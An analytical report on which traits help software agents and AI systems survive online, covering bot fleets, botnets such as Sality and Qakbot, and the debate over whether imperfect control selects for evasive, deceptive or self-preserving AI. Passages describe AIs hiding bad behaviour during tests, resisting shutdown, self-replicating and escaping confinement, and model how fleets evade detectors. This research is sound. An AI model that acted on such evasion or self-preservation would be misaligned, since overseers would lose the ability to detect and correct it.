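# Which Traits Help Software Agents Survive on the Internet

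## What survival and selection mean for programs on the internet

Software agents are programs that act on the internet without a person directing each step. They range from scripts of a few lines to systems built on large language models. They tend to appear soon after a platform opens. The discussion platform Reddit opened in June 2005, and the oldest bot account in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, a 2026 study by Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, dates from that December. Nearly every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and decides whether to keep, copy, change or drop it.

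Crawlers are the most familiar kind of software agent. A crawler fetches a web page, then follows its links and fetches those pages too, which is how search engines build their indexes. Site owners can list the pages they want crawlers to leave alone in a file called robots.txt, but under the Internet Engineering Task Force's standard, these rules are requests and don't block access.

Social media bots run accounts on platforms such as X and Reddit. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2026) defines them as software that mimics human behaviour, including customer-service and news bots as well as those that spread disinformation. This definition is a little narrow, since many bots are openly identified as bots.

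NIST, the US standards agency, defines a botnet as a network of computers that criminals have infected and manage remotely. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. It is also self-contained, according to the US government definition in the IADC Lexicon. IEEE, the engineers' association, distinguishes it from a virus, which has to attach itself to an existing program or file.

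In an AI agent, a language model chooses the actions. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report for *Fortune*, describes agents that click links and fill in forms. It cites a measurement by the security firm HUMAN that traffic from these agents grew 7,851% in a year. In the week of the report, an OpenAI model got out of its developer's confinement.

### Two pressures

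Operator retention means that operators keep and copy the agents that serve their purposes and let the others lapse. Platform removal means that platforms, site owners, hosting firms, security companies and the police block, suspend, seize or delete the agents they do not want. The two can conflict. For example, an account that never posts does little that a platform would notice, but its operator also has little reason to keep it.

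Outsiders often cannot tell which pressure ended an agent, because a bot that its operator abandoned looks the same to them as one that a platform caught. The number of active bots on Reddit began to fall at the start of 2022, more than a year before Reddit announced that it would charge for access to its programming interface. Sun and colleagues also warn that an account was not necessarily deleted just because its recorded posts stop. Some operators presumably lost interest or stopped paying for a server.

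### Lewontin's three conditions

Under either pressure, some variants may last longer or leave more copies than others because of their traits. This differential survival is only part of what biologists mean by evolution. The usual short statement of the rest comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions, and each has a fairly direct reading for software:

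1. *Variation.* Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour. Programs differ in their code and settings, in how fast they send requests or how often they post. AI agents differ also in the underlying model and its instructions.
2. *Differential reproduction.* Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates. A program reproduces when another copy of it starts running, whether a worm made the copy or an operator opened a new account with the old software.
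3. *Inheritance.* Parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. For a program, this means that the new copy keeps whatever helped the old one last.

Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance and thought culture would work as well as genes. So an operator who notes which accounts lasted and sets up the next batch to match provides inheritance, even if every line of code is new.

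Philosophers have since questioned the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that it is enough for the trait to be heritable, even if fitness is not. If tall parents have more children and the children grow up tall, height spreads, even if it gives the children no advantage. Likewise, a trait that helps bots survive one purge can spread through the fleet and be useless in the next purge because the platform has changed its detector.

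Godfrey-Smith also considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection theoretically unimportant, so an operator's choices count as selection. Variation doesn't have to be random either, but selection may explain less when variation is directed, as much of it is on the internet. If an engineer studies a platform's rules and writes a bot to suit them, the bot's low profile comes from the engineer, not from a later purge that the bot survives.

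*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same conditions to AI agents in general. Whether AI already evolves in this sense is disputed. The question is much easier to answer for a single bot fleet, because someone could in principle count its accounts.

### The copy, the lineage and the business

A report that a botnet "survived" can refer to a running copy, meaning one process on one machine or one live account. It can also refer to the lineage, meaning programs descended from one another by copying or by reuse of code, weights or design. Or it can refer to the operator's business, which may continue with entirely different software.

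The Sality botnet shows that the survival of a program's copies, its lineage and the business behind it can differ. According to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, it began in 2003 as a virus that infected program files and later became a network of infected machines that communicated directly, with no central server. For roughly its last eight years it mainly distributed a program that diverted cryptocurrency payments, which brought in at least $150,000. On 31 August 2026 authorities in four countries, working with the security company CrowdStrike, cut more than 15,000 infected computers off from the operator. The copies remained on those machines but could no longer take commands or download new malware. By then the lineage had lasted 23 years. The business may not be finished, since nobody has arrested or publicly named the operator.

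Qakbot is nearly the opposite case, because the business behind it may have survived the deletion of many copies of the malware. In 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* that the malware had infected more than 700,000 computers and was being deleted from them. When the department later announced charges against the alleged leader, an FBI official said he had continued supplying malware to ransomware gangs by other methods.

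The levels matter because survival at one level can be a by-product of something at another. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, a paper on whether the whole biosphere can undergo selection, illustrates this with squirrels. If grey squirrels forage better than red ones and the reds die out, the grey species has outlasted the red, but selection acted only on individual squirrels. Similarly, one malware family may outlast another because its operator lives where the police cannot reach, rather than because of anything in its code.

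### Four ways to last

Evasion is any trait that lowers the chance that someone will detect or remove an agent, whether or not anyone intended that effect. Sality's lack of a central server counts by this definition, because defenders had no single server to seize.

An agent survives by tolerance when those who could remove it choose to leave it alone. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, reported that in 2025 Google's crawler, Googlebot, sent it more requests than any other bot, while robots.txt files shut out AI crawlers completely more often than any other agents. Googlebot does not hide, and site owners presumably put up with it because they want to appear in search results. Reddit went beyond tolerating one bot and adopted it. AutoModerator began as a community member's moderation bot, Reddit made it an official tool around 2015, and it has since posted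 more than 600 million comments.

An operation can also outlast its individual agents through replaceability. An operator who loses half of a fleet every month and refills it at little cost can keep the operation running indefinitely, even though the accounts last only about two months on average.

Self-preservation is anything an agent does to stop, postpone or undo an attempt to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it. The agent itself must act in response to the threat, so a quiet posting schedule that an operator chose in advance would only be evasion.

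These four need separate evidence because the same observation can fit several of them. A ten-year-old bot account may be well hidden, or its platform may have known about it for years and tolerated it. A botnet may stay the same size because its infections last or because new ones quickly replace those it loses. Sality's design probably helped it survive, but it may also have been a low priority for takedown because it made little money. Published accounts do not show how much each factor contributed.

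The traits that help a program evade removal can be the opposite of those that lead people to tolerate it. A crawler that announces its name makes it easy for site owners to let it in, but a spam bot that did the same would be blocked. Self-preservation in a laboratory is poor evidence that an agent would survive outside it, because an agent that resists being switched off gives its operator a strong reason to abandon the whole line of agents.

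### A worked example

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts on a platform. Of these, 900 are conspicuous and the platform removes half of them each month. The other 100 are inconspicuous and lose 10% a month. (The numbers are invented.) After three months the survivors are

900 × 0.5³ ≈ 113 conspicuous accounts, and
100 × 0.9³ ≈ 73 inconspicuous ones.

The share of inconspicuous accounts has risen from 10% to 39%, although no account has changed and there are fewer inconspicuous accounts than before.

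If the operator restores the population to 1,000 by copying survivors in proportion to their numbers, the share stays at 39%, and the next round of removals starts from there. If the operator instead creates the 815 or so replacements in the original nine-to-one mix, the share drops to about 15%. When the cycle repeats every three months, the share becomes much higher under the first policy than under the second.

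| Just after the refill at | Share inconspicuous, copying survivors | Share inconspicuous, original mix |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 3 months | 39% | 15% |
| 6 months | 79% | 19% |
| 9 months | 96% | 22% |

With copying, each cycle multiplies the ratio of inconspicuous to conspicuous accounts by 0.729/0.125, or about 5.8, so the inconspicuous type soon takes over. With the original mix, the inconspicuous share rises slowly and levels off at about 26%, because each refill then adds as many conspicuous accounts as the platform has removed. If the platform stopped its purges, natural turnover would erase even that gain. The platform behaves the same way in both columns, but only the first has inheritance. The operator supplies it by copying accounts, and need not know what the survivors have in common.

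Removal alone changes the mix of types in a population. Godfrey-Smith discusses a nearly identical case, which he calls "culling", where there are two types, one dies of disease faster than the other, and there are no births. He tentatively concludes that culling is part of evolution by natural selection but is not enough by itself.

Researchers don't agree on what counts as selection. Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, use "sorting" for any difference in birth and death rates, whatever its cause, and keep "selection" for one process that causes such differences. *Exploring tumorigenesis as a process of phenotypic state-space exploration and selective funneling*, a cancer paper, adopts the biologist Ford Doolittle's idea of natural selection "for survival alone". By that definition, the rise from 10% to 39% would already count as selection. Under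 either definition, the rise does not accumulate unless something carries it forward.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) argues that a single entity can adapt without reproducing if it varies, if some of its states persist longer than others, and if it has enough memory that each new state resembles the recent ones. The paper's example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters, spun once a second. Finding a particular phrase would take around 10²⁵ years if every wheel were spun each time, but at most about ten minutes on average if each wheel stayed put once it showed the right letter. A long-running crawler adapts in the same way if its operator keeps adjusting its settings but leaves alone whatever has stopped causing blocks. When accounts are refilled in the original mix, by contrast, each new account starts from scratch.

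### Survivors, and agents nobody saw

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole population by the members that lasted long enough to be studied. In the example above, 10% of the accounts the operator made were inconspicuous. Even with accurate counts, a researcher who samples the live accounts after three months will find that 39% are inconspicuous, and one who works from the platform's list of suspended accounts will find about 3%.

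Real datasets have this problem on a large scale. Sun and colleagues drew their 3,389 Reddit bots from sites that collect users' "good bot" and "bad bot" votes, and required at least ten votes for each bot. They note that covert bots may delete their accounts before reaching ten votes, which skews the sample towards long-lived, active and benevolent bots. The sample is therefore not evidence that benevolence helps bots last, because the voting rule would produce much the same picture whether or not it did. The number of recognised bots fell after 2021, but this does not show that Reddit has less automation, because newer bots may be harder to recognise.

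People tend to check whether a Twitter account is a bot only after it has been around long enough to leave a record. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analysed more than a million checks by members of the public using Botometer, a service that scores how automated an account looks. The median account was 1,418 days old when first checked, compared with 728 days for the background population, and only 4.4% were 30 days old or younger, compared with 9.2%. A collection of bots built from such checks will therefore underrepresent those that the platform removed in their first weeks.

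Deletion also makes survival harder to study. Researchers who study Twitter usually share only the ID numbers of posts and accounts, so anyone reusing the data has to download the content again, and by then some of it is gone. *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023) found that account suspensions were the main cause of this loss, so the data is missing suspended accounts that a study of survival needs to include. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes accounts whose promotional posts stayed up only briefly. About 87% of these accounts had appeared silent for at least a month, so anyone collecting data afterwards would have mistaken many working bots for abandoned accounts.

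The opposite mistake is to count people as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had classed as social bots and could not find a single bot among them. This seriously undermines the studies they examined, but perhaps not every use of Botometer, since Elmas found that Twitter was more likely to suspend accounts that many people had suspected. Platforms have less reason to remove ordinary users, so in survival research, humans wrongly labelled as bots would look like exceptionally durable bots.

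No statistical correction can fully account for agents that nobody detected. Even the total amount of bot traffic is uncertain. Osmonbekov reports that Cloudflare saw bots overtake humans in June 2026, with 57.5% of webpage requests, while the technology group Thales says this happened in 2023. No company sees the whole web, and detection systems count only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. The agents best at evading detection are the least likely to be counted, so a finding that few agents evade detection is weak evidence by itself.

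### What a study has to observe

To show that selection favoured a trait, a study first needs a record of the variants present at the start, including those that soon failed. Without that record, researchers can't tell a trait that spread from one that was common all along.

The next requirement is a record of what happened to each agent and why: which ones a platform removed, which ones their operators dropped, and which were still running unnoticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry notes that a difference in variants' reproduction rates does not by itself show that the variation caused the difference, or that the same thing would happen if the process were rerun. In the account example, inconspicuous accounts would need to survive more often than conspicuous accounts of the same age doing the same job, over several purges.

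Last, the study needs evidence of what the operator copied next. Without it, researchers sometimes try to infer selection from its results. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report on selection outside biology, accepts this only where the pattern is a specific and unambiguous signature of selection. A population full of stealthy bots doesn't meet that standard, since deliberate design or a biased sample could also produce it. Copying is also the hardest part for an outsider to observe, because the operator usually has the records unless the police have seized them.

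## The theoretical argument over whether removal breeds evasion

Since 2023, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued about whether evolution will give AI agents traits that nobody wants, including skill at escaping control. Part of the argument applies to any software agent. If a platform removes the agents it detects and operators copy the survivors, the next generation will be harder to detect. This inference holds under certain conditions, and most of the dispute is about whether AI meets them and what else would evolve along with evasion.

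### From competition to selfish traits

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that companies and armed forces that hand more work to AI agents will outperform those that don't, so human oversight will shrink even if nobody wants it to. He then argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Agents will vary because users adapt them to different jobs under different restrictions. For example, one firm might forbid its agent to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. New agents will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, data and designs, and some agents will spread more than others.

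Traits that make an AI useful tend to spread, but so do traits that only make it appear useful. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to switch off and the other so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be a nuisance. People are more likely to switch off the first, so the second tends to last longer, even if neither wants to survive. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the intent. Such behaviour doesn't always involve self-preservation, since an agent may spread more of its information by sacrificing itself for similar agents.

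His argument about deception comes closest to the claim that removal breeds evasion. In a large population, perhaps only a few agents can hide bad behaviour. Humans are less likely to turn those few off, because they don't look dangerous, and so the ability to hide becomes more common. Tests may not help, since an agent could behave well during a test and badly the rest of the time. Volkswagen's software similarly changed how its cars' engines ran during emissions tests.

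Lewontin's conditions establish that some selection would occur, but not which traits it would favor. The example of the two AIs works only if everything else is equal. A buyer who worries about losing control might choose the AI with the better off switch, and that AI would then spread. Hendrycks answers that competition leaves buyers little choice, so he sees no useful distinction between natural and artificial selection here.

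### Domestication and going feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this distinction matters a great deal. They start from Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several scales, including how faithfully traits are copied and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. In a typical Darwinian population, variation is plentiful, most changes are small and offspring inherit from only a few parents. AI development is far from typical, because companies borrow from each other, engineers make large changes at once and, most importantly, people choose what to keep.

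Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals. They count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Dog breeders often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding, which made dogs docile. That process meets all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but produced the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

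They also deny that market competition must make products more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators punished accidents. They accept that AI will be harder to regulate than aviation, since it has more uses and its developers understand it less well, but they don't think either difference would favour selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich's reassurance is conditional. They expect that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision, and the copies varied, natural selection would produce agents that resist being switched off, much as an animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and breeds on its own.

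Boudry and Friederich's reply does not, however, refute the central inference for spam bots and malware. These programs are domesticated by their definition, because operators mostly decide what to copy, but operators want programs that don't get caught. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since some breeders want aggressive dogs. Domestication does give a reason to expect that a program will obey its own operator, but the same bot could still be evasive towards a platform. Much of the debate conflates evasion with self-preservation.

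*Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) reviews what happens when domesticated animals and plants escape and become feral. It finds that adaptation can be rapid and is not simply domestication in reverse. Among 23 plants that had become weeds or invasive, about half came from a single domesticated lineage and the rest from crosses with other crops or wild relatives. Sometimes the crosses did better than either parent, as with the wild radish of California. The nearest equivalent in software would be an escaped agent that picked up useful code from elsewhere. But feral animals may still carry some survival traits from their wild ancestors. AI systems have no such ancestors, so we can't infer from biology how quickly a feral one would adapt.

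### Imperfect control and the antibiotic comparison

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took a more worried view in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They wrote about evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They expect ecosystem scenarios to produce cheating, parasitism and deception, as has happened even in very simple digital worlds such as Tierra.

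In a passage that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they argue that any imperfect containment measure selects most strongly for ways around that measure. Widespread use of antibiotics promotes resistance in this way, and they expect attempts to control evolvable AI to do the same unless the control is "100% efficient". In a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they conclude that humans must keep absolute, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Roboticists had already made similar proposals. *Robot Evolution*, for example, suggests that evolving robots should reproduce only in a central facility that can also halt the process.

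The PNAS paper objects to the comparison with domestic animals because breeders chose traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which have little to do with whether the animal can be controlled. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets humans stay in charge. Boudry answers that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control. Chess favours his case, since a chess program can act only on the board. An agent with internet access has many more ways to cause trouble, intentionally or not.

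Their second objection is that selection continues after release. A developer may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, other users for evasion of filters, and attackers for offensive ability. They say that when anyone can download and modify a model, the result resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry replies that these users are still breeders. Thousands of independent breeders produced many kinds of dog, so he expects many selectors to pull AI in different directions too.

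Boudry's reply is fairly convincing for a trait like dominance, which few users would want, but weaker for evasion. Dog breeders wanted different things from their dogs, whereas everyone who runs spam bots on the same platform faces the same filter. They all have a reason to select bots that evade it, even if they otherwise want different things from them.

### When the inference holds

The inference from removal to evasion needs three things: variation in evasion that new copies inherit, removal that is neither perfect nor negligible, and a cost of evasion below its benefit. A small model shows how they fit together. Let *p* be the share of conspicuous accounts that survive a month and *q* the share of inconspicuous ones. Inconspicuous accounts post less and so earn less, which leads the operator to make fewer copies of each survivor. Call this shortfall *c*. The inconspicuous type gains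 ground only if

(1 − *c*) × *q* > *p*, or in other words *c* < 1 − *p*/*q*.

The removal rates below are invented. The last column shows how many accounts each inconspicuous survivor must become, counting itself, to keep its type's numbers steady, leaving out the drawbacks of evasion.

| Conspicuous accounts removed per month | Inconspicuous accounts removed per month | Evasion spreads if its cost is below | Accounts needed per survivor |
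|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 10% | 44% | 1.1 |
| 95% | 90% | 50% | 10 |
| 99% | 99% | never spreads | 100 |

When few accounts are removed, even a small loss of earnings is enough to stop evasion from spreading, and an operator would do better to run conspicuous accounts and accept the occasional ban. But if 50% of conspicuous accounts are removed and only 10% of inconspicuous ones, an inconspicuous account can produce up to 44% fewer copies and still spread faster.

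Removal is much harsher in the third row than in the second, but it favours evasion only slightly more. The strength of selection depends on the ratio between the two types' survival rates, not on how many accounts the platform removes overall. In the last row, only 1% of accounts survive, but evasion has no advantage because the detector catches both types equally well. So control doesn't have to be 100% efficient to avoid selecting for evasion among the existing types. That would change if a new variant appeared that the detector missed, which is the danger Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have in mind. Heavy removal would give such a variant a huge advantage, but it also leaves fewer copies in which one could arise.

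Imperfect control can eliminate a population if it removes agents faster than they are replaced. Smallpox vaccination eradicated the disease without reaching everybody. If control removes 90% of the inconspicuous accounts each month, they will disappear unless the survivors multiply tenfold in that time. That is difficult for a program that must find new machines to infect, but it may be trivial for an operator who can open accounts in bulk.

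The antibiotic comparison is useful because bacteria often meet all three conditions and because it suggests remedies. *Towards evolutionary predictions*, a review of attempts to forecast evolution, describes efforts to prevent or reverse resistance by predicting how bacteria will respond to treatment. *Evolutionary biology and genetic techniques for insect control* attributes faster resistance to blanket use of broad-spectrum antibiotics and recommends better diagnosis, narrower drugs and combinations of treatments. A platform could similarly combine unrelated signals, so that an account that evades one is still caught by another.

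The comparison with antibiotic resistance is weakest on how quickly the defence can change. Bacteria become resistant to existing antibiotics faster than researchers develop new ones, but a platform can change its detector overnight and make agents' inherited evasion tactics useless.

### Operators who plan ahead

Bacteria cannot study an antibiotic and redesign themselves, but bot operators can study a platform. To see what difference this makes, it helps to use the Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits. In its standard form it is

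Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is the value of a trait, *w* is the number of copies an individual leaves, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, that is, whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second measures how far the copies differ from their parents for any reason, including an engineer's redesign.

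In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts, three months of removals raised the inconspicuous share from 10% to 39%, so the first term is 29 percentage points. What happens next depends on how the operator refills the fleet, if each new account counts as the offspring of a survivor:

- Exact copies of the survivors make the second term zero.
- Replacements in the original mix make it about −24 points, which takes the share down to 15%.
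- An operator who works out what the platform is catching can make every replacement inconspicuous. The second term is then about +49 points, and the share jumps to 89%.

With exact copying, the fleet reaches only 79% after two full cycles. The operator who understands the detector gets further in one cycle, mostly through design. Foresight therefore makes the process less Darwinian, as Boudry and Friederich say, but it also makes evasion spread faster.

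An operator who plans ahead may also choose not to evade detection. The operator might decide that replacing removed agents costs less than hiding them, move to a platform with weaker enforcement, or give up. Natural selection doesn't involve comparing these options in advance. Whether removal breeds evasion in a planned fleet therefore depends partly on costs, such as the price of new accounts.

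AI agents may eventually do this planning themselves. According to a Stuff article on the PNAS paper, a language model could predict what functions it needs to replicate and survive, then find code that provides them, without waiting for a lucky mutation. Boudry and Friederich would not call this blind selection, since an AI that directs its own development is choosing with foresight, but calling it something else does not protect a platform. The important question is then whether the agent aims to survive, and we can't determine that from evolutionary theory alone if evolution didn't produce the agent.

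### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had published his objections as an essay, a version of which appeared in Quillette in May as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). PNAS then printed a condensed version as a commentary, together with a reply from the original authors. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) first appeals to the precautionary principle, arguing that if experts consider the collapse of society a possible outcome, regulators should prepare for the worst. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels. This disagreement is about how to act under uncertainty and has no bearing on whether removal breeds evasion.

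Müller and colleagues argue that evaluation of complex AI will have to be "phenotypic", meaning that testers can judge a system only by its behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. This shows that people can breed successfully without understanding the mechanism, but it doesn't show that they notice rare failures in time, and his own paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous.

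The reply argues that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, which could help them gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry denies that today's language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern affects how many copies of its genes survive, but a deployed model's future spread does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

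That is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, in which Boudry says that deceptive behaviour reduces fitness because AI companies retrain their models and select against it in later releases. If so, there is a feedback loop after all, but it acts only on the deception that companies notice. Whether this makes later models more honest or better at hiding deception depends on how much the companies miss. Boudry and Friederich make a better objection in their paper, that a Darwinian account needs deception to build up over many generations without the developers ever responding effectively.

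The two sides also disagree about how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues cite laboratory reports of AI systems copying themselves, but acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Boudry accepts that self-replicating agents would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing them, but he doubts that current techniques are producing them. The PNAS paper presents the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own coding agents, as a step towards open-ended evolution, but the system still scores those agents on benchmarks that humans chose.

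A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone makes it measurable. They propose to check five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit;
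- whether it has some source of variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning;
- whether anything selects among the variants, from benchmarks and market performance to evasion;
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computing, robots or the like.

An ordinary bot fleet would meet most of these criteria, but not the first, if one counts the operator as part of the system. Rana and Singh seem to recognise the importance of the first criterion, because their conditions for release include a ban on agents that acquire cloud resources or deploy themselves without supervision. Despite the paper's title, they offer rules but no numerical thresholds. Their most useful proposal may be that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memory, tools and model merges. These records would show which variants led to which, though criminal operators would not keep them for regulators.

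### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks even feral AI would not be catastrophic, mainly because of the history of malware. In a comment under his essay, he calls computer viruses and worms a "decades-long natural experiment" in self-propagating software. They have been loose since the 1980s, "constantly mutating", and have not taken over the internet. He expects feral AI to end up in a similar arms race with no permanent winner.

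Boudry's earlier paper with Friederich makes this precedent less reassuring. It lists "most computer viruses" as a marginal case of natural selection because they reproduce without any source of variation. If that is right, most viruses could not have evolved evasion by themselves, so their failure to take over is weak evidence about programs that could. Some viruses do alter their own code, as Boudry notes, but an author designed them to change the file's appearance, which doesn't mean they can acquire new ways of surviving.

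The absence of catastrophe is also the wrong measure of whether removal breeds evasion. Malware could become far more evasive over thirty years without causing a disaster if detection improved at the same pace, as in an arms race.

Researchers can test the precedent by comparing successive variants within a malware lineage. If removal breeds evasion, later variants should be better than their ancestors at getting past the detectors that removed those ancestors, and the improvement should be larger in lineages that defenders attacked more heavily. But if people wrote nearly all of the changes, the record would be evidence about operators who plan ahead and much weaker evidence about feral AI.

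### Observations that would separate the sides

Boudry describes today's AI as totally domesticated, while Müller and colleagues think current trends are moving slowly towards an ecosystem. Judging between these views requires counting the running copies that no person decided to start and checking whether those copies start others. A single agent that escaped and was shut down the same day would show that containment had failed, but not that a population was evolving.

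Comparing variants of one openly available model could settle the dispute about downstream users. If selection by many users works as it did in dogs, variants from unconnected users should diverge. If Müller and colleagues are right, the same unwanted traits should keep reappearing, and evasion in particular should be more common among variants used on platforms with strict filters than elsewhere.

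It is less clear whether an agent that becomes better at evading outsiders also becomes harder for its own operator to control. A laboratory could train some copies of a model to get past a filter and others to do an equally difficult but harmless job, then try to shut down both groups. If the first group resisted more, that would suggest that learning to evade also produces self-preservation. No difference would support Boudry's view that a drive to survive has to come from somewhere else.

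For deception, one could compare successive releases on two sets of tests, one that the developer used to correct the model and one that the developer never saw. If domestication is working, deception should fall on both. If it fell only on the first, the developer would have removed only the deception it knew how to find.

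## Mathematical models and experiments with self-copying programs

Researchers can check the argument about removal and evasion more easily when they set all the conditions themselves, either in equations or in simulations of self-copying programs. Equations show what follows from a set of assumptions. Simulations sometimes produce behaviour that nobody assumed, but they can't show how common their conditions are on the internet.

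### A lineage that can fail all at once

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) look for conditions under which selection would favour AI systems that serve people, even though doing so takes resources the systems could otherwise use to copy themselves. In their model, a lineage consists of many AI instances that share the same weights and infrastructure. Each instance either serves humans or puts everything it earns into making more copies. Lo and Zhao call these behaviours "aligned" and "self-directed", but the model does not depend on what an AI wants.

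A generation in the model is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. Most generations are normal, but occasionally a failure such as a fault in the shared weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown hits every instance of the lineage at once. Instances then continue only if they can restore themselves or humans restore them.

The model uses these symbols:

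- *f* is the share of instances that serve humans.
- *p* is the chance that a generation brings a shared failure.
- *m* is the number of copies that a self-directed instance leaves in a normal generation.
- *c* is the fraction of those copies that an instance gives up by serving humans.
- *h*<sub>A</sub> is the number of copies that an instance leaves after a failure without human help.
- *h*<sub>H</sub> is the number that human restoration adds.
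- *s* is the accuracy of human targeting. Humans restore a serving instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* = 1 is perfect and *s* = ½ is no better than a coin toss.

If humans help only after failures, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

*I*(*f*) = *p* log[*h*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *s*)*h*<sub>H</sub> + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*<sub>H</sub>] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

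The first term covers failures, when having more serving instances helps the lineage, and the second covers normal generations, when having more hurts it. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so a total loss after nine doublings still leaves the lineage with nothing.

In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, failures occur in 5% of generations. A self-directed instance leaves two copies in a normal generation, and serving reduces that number by 10%. Humans restore one copy of each serving instance, with perfect targeting, and the lineage cannot restore itself. With these values, the formula gives the following results.

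| Share serving humans | Copies per instance, normal generation | Copies per instance, after a failure | Average copies | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 1.90 | dies out |
| 10% | 1.98 | 0.10 | 1.89 | × 1.71 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 0.50 | 1.83 | × 1.78 |
| 100% | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.76 | × 1.75 |

The lineage that only copies itself has the highest average, but the first failure wipes it out. The best long-run mix is for half the instances to copy themselves and half to serve humans. After 100 generations, a lineage with this mix would typically be about five times as large as one in which every instance serves humans. Like insurance, serving humans slightly reduces growth in most generations and provides a large benefit in a few.

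This result depends on instances failing together. If they failed one at a time, the lineage with the highest average would win, which is the one that never serves anybody. Platform removals differ in the same way. A takedown can hit a whole botnet at once, whereas a platform that suspends accounts one by one may never cause a shared failure. Lo and Zhao don't discuss botnets, but an operator who rebuilds after a takedown has the same role as the humans in their model. If the operator rebuilds only the programs that were useful, takedowns favour usefulness to the operator, which may or may not include being hard to find.

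### How accurate humans have to be

From the growth formula, Lo and Zhao derive the share of serving instances that selection favours:

*f*\* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>)/(2*s* − 1)

Negative results count as zero, and results above one count as one. In the example, *p*/*c* is 0.05/0.10, or 50%, and the other two terms are zero. The middle term grows when humans restore instances that did nothing for them. The last term grows when the lineage can restore itself and so needs less human help.

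Two thresholds follow. Selection favours some service to humans only if the accuracy of targeting is above

*s*<sub>min</sub> = [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *h*<sub>A</sub>/*h*<sub>H</sub>) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

and, equivalently, only if the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity, is below

*h*<sub>max</sub> = (2*s* − 1)*p*/[(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

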